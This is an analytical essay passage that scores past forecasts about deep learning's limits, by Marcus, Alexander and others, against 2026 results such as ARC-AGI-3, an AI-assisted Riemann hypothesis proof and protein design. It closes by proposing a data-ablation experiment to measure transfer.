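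Marcus scored the essay in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), marking nearly all of its claims "still true" or "pending". Many of them, such as the claim that systems "frequently succumb to stupid errors", have no threshold. The claim that self-driving cars had no commercial rollout can be checked. Driverless cars now carry paying passengers, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call them safer than human drivers in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). The doubt about self-driving cars still holds by a stricter standard. The AI researcher Yann LeCun pointed out in November 2026 that there is still no "level-5" car, one that can drive anywhere a person can (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

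LeCun added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of driving data. A reader replied that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. Both are right. The 20 hours are experience with the target task, the 17 years provide prior knowledge, and Chollet's formula would count both against the learner.

The forecast in the 2022 essay is harder to score. According to *Five ways in which the last 3 months* (Marcus, 2025), the essay's key claim was that adding data and computing power to existing language models would not be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as flexible as a person. Marcus also conceded there that he had not foreseen in the essay how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing researched reports, might work. No leading system of 2026 tests the key claim in isolation, because developers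 have added reinforcement learning, tools and harnesses as well as more data and computing power.

A weaker reading, that scaling would soon stop producing improvements, has been wrong so far. OpenAI's base models improved faster after February 2026 than before it, and Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence in July that the gains were about to end. The researchers its title refers to, including LeCun, doubt only that scaling is enough.

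Marcus now counts the traditional programming that companies have added around their models as a vindication. He told an interviewer in November that companies have been doing this since late 2023 and do not want to admit it, according to Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026). The same article reports an estimate that 98.4% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

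That percentage counts lines in the wrapper and leaves out the model, so it cannot show which of them produces the system's results. Marcus also describes symbolic AI as really computer programming, and by that definition almost any product would confirm the prediction. Swapping one part at a time is more informative, and on ARC-AGI-3 it showed that both the model and the harness contributed.

### The scores

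In the table, "description" means a claim about systems that existed at the time. The thresholds for Marcus's 2018 claim are the illustrative ones from the three versions given earlier.

| Expectation | Kind | Measurable version | Original value | Best current value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus 2018, fragility | Description | A network keeps less than 80% of its score after one minor change | 48% with distractors | About 98% or more, on a similar test; no known rerun | True of the reading systems, false of the best image classifiers; current models pass the similar test |
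| Marcus 2018, saved examples | Description | Earlier training leaves a network needing over half the target data | None given | 0.2%, English to Python (2021) | False for that pair |
| Marcus 2018, unfamiliar tasks | Forecast to January 2028 | No system built from deep learning alone reaches 80% of average human performance | None given | 81.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, 100% with an adapter | Refuted if the games were unfamiliar and the harness is allowed |
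| Lake and Baroni 2018, networks trained on SCAN alone | Description | Recurrent networks fail the jump and length splits | 1.2% and 20.8% | Does not apply | True |
| The same finding, read as a limit on all neural networks | Forecast | No network passes either split | 1.2% and 20.8% | At least 99% on both | Refuted |
| Cremer's pessimists, target data | Forecast | Each new skill needs a large set of examples | None given | 14 examples on SCAN | Refuted for some tasks |
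| Cremer's pessimists, total data | Forecast | A system needs far more data than a person does, counting pretraining | None given | No measured ratio | Holds so far |
| Marcus 2022, novelty | Description | Deep learning loses to symbolic programs at NetHack | 3 to 1 | No known rerun | True of that contest, which tested in-distribution generalisation |
| Marcus 2022, limits of scale | Forecast | Scale alone will not produce AGI | None given | No leading system relies on scale alone | Untested |
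| Marcus 2024, self-driving cars | Description | No commercial rollout | None | Paid rides, but no level-5 car | Overtaken, except for level 5 |

The descriptions are mostly accurate for the systems they described. The forecasts that could be scored numerically did worse. Several others can't be scored because the people who made them never said what would count against them. These include forecasts from the optimists who were interviewed. One thought existing techniques "would certainly work given evolutionary amounts of compute", which no experiment could test.

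The verdict on unfamiliar tasks is the least certain, because only the developers know whether they trained their models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

### Proofs that nobody could have memorised

Open mathematical problems avoid one part of that difficulty, because a proof that does not yet exist cannot be in the training data. AI systems solved many such problems in 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* lists an Erdős problem in May, the Navier-Stokes problem in September and 706 significant results that OpenAI released together in October. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, and the positions of those zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The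 proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Forecasters had not expected this. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A panel of forecasters with good track records gave only a 10% chance that AI would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems.

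The proof rules out the strongest form of the memorisation argument, but nobody has measured how far Claude had to go beyond its training data. Alpöge's announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives some clues. The argument builds on a published one by Stepanov that settles a related problem about function fields. Stepanov's method relies on multiplicity, roughly how many times over a function is zero at a point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting. Claude then suggested how to imitate multiplicity, using a chain of steps called theta lifts whose length grows with the square root of the problem's size. The decisive combination of ideas was not in the literature.

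OpenAI's model had already proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, on 6 October, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating still called the full proof a "very big leap forward".

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubted that it generalises, for three reasons: Alpöge guided the work for months; the work depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics with no counterpart in medicine or business; and a computer can verify answers in mathematics but not in most other subjects. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, an astonishing feat that led to little else.

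The first two reasons concern what to name as the system. The system that proved the Riemann hypothesis was Claude working with Alpöge, Lean and mathlib over several months. Alpöge reports that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", but we don't know how far Claude would have got alone or with a less gifted partner. Marcus also reported hearing of no new techniques, which is hard to reconcile with Alpöge's account of the theta lifts.

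The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker. Deep Blue could not play draughts or write a letter. Claude is a general model, and people use the same family of models for programming, translation and puzzle games. But that breadth can come from training on each of those things separately, and Deep Blue would also have been broader if IBM had built in more games.

Mowshowitz also quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that can be definitely tested. This is a claim about the training methods, and it could be true without any transfer. If developers can use the same methods to train a model that is good at chemistry, the methods are general. Transfer would mean that the mathematics training itself had made the model better at chemistry.

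We can't calculate a success rate from the 706 proofs or from the old lists of failures, because neither includes the number of problems attempted. If OpenAI's model attempted 1,000 problems, it solved most of them, but if it attempted 100,000, it solved fewer than 1%.

### Robots and proteins

General models have also moved into fields that used to need specialised ones. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed signs of binding to all five targets.

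These results look more like transfer than a proof does, because people don't usually think of controlling a body as a language task. But neither includes the comparison needed to show transfer. The 61% has no baseline, which is a larger problem than its margin of error. That margin is about 10 points, or wider if episodes of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Robotics papers, control software, simulator manuals and decades of protein research are all on the web, so both subjects were probably in the training data. In the protein work, specialised models also helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the result is partly due to them.

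A robot experiment from Tufts University points the other way. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), describes it as support for hybrids of networks and symbolic programs. The robots had to solve the Tower of Hanoi:

| System | Three blocks | Four blocks, not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Network with a symbolic planner | 95% | 78% |
| Best vision-language-action model | 34% | Failed |

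A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The hybrid kept 82% of its score on the larger puzzle, which would pass the threshold in the fragility version of Marcus's claim. The network alone started at 34%, so a floor effect exaggerates its collapse. The hybrid also had a planner suited to the puzzle, much as Schema Networks was given a list of the objects in Breakout. The experiment is good evidence that such a planner generalises to a fourth block. It is weaker evidence about Astra, a much larger model trained on much more data.

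### Marcus's case and Scott Alexander's reply

Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about these issues in 2022, when GPT-3 was new. Marcus had published lists of questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. Alexander noted that the next model usually got most of them right and expected this to continue. Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think OpenAI had fixed the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world". Marcus offered to bet that, within a day of getting GPT-4, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning.

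Alexander declined the bet, in a post on Astral Codex Ten, because Marcus would obviously win. It could not have settled much. If two people try 500 questions in a day, they will find 200 failures in a model that gets 40% wrong and 10 in one that gets 2% wrong, and 10 is still enough for an article. To test whether the underlying problem is shrinking, a critic would have to write new questions of the same kind for each model, without choosing them for difficulty, and report the share each model gets wrong.

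GPT-2 had about 1 billion weights and GPT-3 about 100 billion, and a very rough figure for the brain is 100 trillion. Alexander's main argument was that if GPT-3 reasons badly but better than GPT-2, its mistakes are weak evidence that a much larger network would make them too. This is a fair reply to the claim that GPT-2 had refuted learning from data alone, but it does not show that larger networks would succeed. Alexander put the chance that this kind of scaling could work at close to 50%.

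Unlike most people in the dispute, Alexander also gave dated probabilities. He put a 97% chance on someone releasing a language model before 2030 that Marcus would admit was significantly better than those of 2022. Marcus wrote of "obvious and immense progress" in 2024 and named GPT-4, so that prediction came true early. Alexander also gave a 66% chance of a model that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, which it could show, for example, by beating a ten-year-old on Marcus's type of question. That prediction remains open. Alexander had put Marcus's questions to one five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%, but a proper test would need many children and new questions.

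Marcus has since shifted from pointing to particular failures to questioning what produces the successes. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that even solving open problems is not enough to show general intelligence, which requires flexibility and "transfer under novelty". They cite pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they had never seen, though nobody credited the pigeons with abstract thought.

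The pigeons show that success on new examples can come from a shallow rule, an old result about in-distribution generalisation, but they do not show that it always does. Calling one mechanism approximation and another not predicts nothing unless the two would behave differently on some test, and the argument needs to include that test. In Hoffmann's interview *'Not on the Best Path'*, Marcus proposed one in which a system watches a film that is absent from its training data and has to explain the characters' motives, the jokes and the irony as reliably as an average viewer. This has a clear target and a human reference, but it still needs a passing score and a way to mark the answers. There appears to be no published attempt that meets those conditions.

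### Tasks with and without a checkable answer

In a newer criticism, Kapoor and colleagues accept AI's successes but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks, where a program can check the result, and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and do not think deep learning has hit a wall. In their first tests of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

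Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and that its researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using data published by OpenAI and Google, that the tasks AI completes inside those companies are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicted.

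All of this evidence points the same way, and it comes from people with different views about AI. It establishes a gap better than it establishes growth. A result of zero useful evaluations is at the floor, so it cannot show whether models came close, and it needs the share that human researchers' proposals would achieve under the same judges. Reviewers reject plenty of papers by people, too. Whether a gap is growing can also depend on the scale, as invented scores show:

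| | Verifiable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Gap in points | Gap on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50% | 5% | 45 | 2.94 |
| Second year | 80% | 20% | 60 | 2.77 |

The gap grows by 15 points on one scale and shrinks slightly on the other. To claim that it is growing, researchers would need repeated scores on both kinds of task, with open-ended scores that have risen above the bottom of the scale.

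Developers train models heavily with reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks such as mathematics and programming. If that training transferred fully, open-ended work should have improved at a similar rate, so the gap between the two suggests that transfer is incomplete. There may still be some transfer, because training on mathematics may have contributed to the rise in open-ended scores. Huan and colleagues found that training on mathematics improved some other subjects, but their benchmarks mostly had checkable answers too. Running the same comparison with open-ended tasks and human judges would measure transfer to open-ended work.

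### Wide transfer or wide training

In the interview with Hoffmann, Marcus described a 1998 experiment in which a small network learned to copy binary numbers from even examples only. It could copy some new even numbers but failed on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the network had never needed to put a 1 in the last place. A current language model would copy an odd number without difficulty, but its answer doesn't show whether it has learned a general rule for copying or has just seen millions of odd numbers.

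The same doubt applies to most of the successes of 2026. Models may transfer widely, so that training on some subjects prepares them for others, or developers may have trained them on nearly everything. Both explanations predict high scores on almost any test people think of, because people mostly think of subjects that others have written about.

The experiment that would tell them apart is to remove a subject before training. Take protein design:

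1. Train model A on the full collection of data.
2. Train model B, with the same design and the same amount of computing power, on the collection without anything about proteins. Fill the gap with more text on other subjects.
3. Take network C, which has the same design and no pretraining.
4. Give all three the same adaptation budget, such as 1,000 examples of protein design, and score them on the same test.

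The share of the benefit that survives without the subject is then

share from transfer = (B − C) / (A − C)

Here are two invented outcomes:

| | A: full data | B: subject removed | C: no pretraining | Share from transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide transfer | 80% | 70% | 10% | 86% |
| Wide training | 80% | 20% | 10% | 14% |

Removing all the text about proteins is the hardest step, because it turns up in cookery, medicine and court cases, and a filter will miss some of it. Hernandez and colleagues had the same problem with stray Python in English text, and their remedy would work here. Researchers would add back known amounts of protein text and measure how quickly B's score rises. They could also widen the removal in stages, from proteins to all of biology and then to chemistry, to measure how transfer declines as the remaining text gets further from the subject of proteins.

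Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on images by training CLIP only on natural photographs, and their result suggested that broad training data explained the model's performance. Repeating it for a frontier language model would require a second pretraining run. Only a few companies could afford that, and they have little commercial reason to train a deliberately worse model.

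Smaller models would still give useful evidence if researchers repeated the experiment at several sizes. Alexander's view implies that the share from transfer should rise as models grow, because larger networks would learn more general patterns. If Marcus is right that scale mainly lets models handle more examples, A should keep improving with size and data while B stays close to C.
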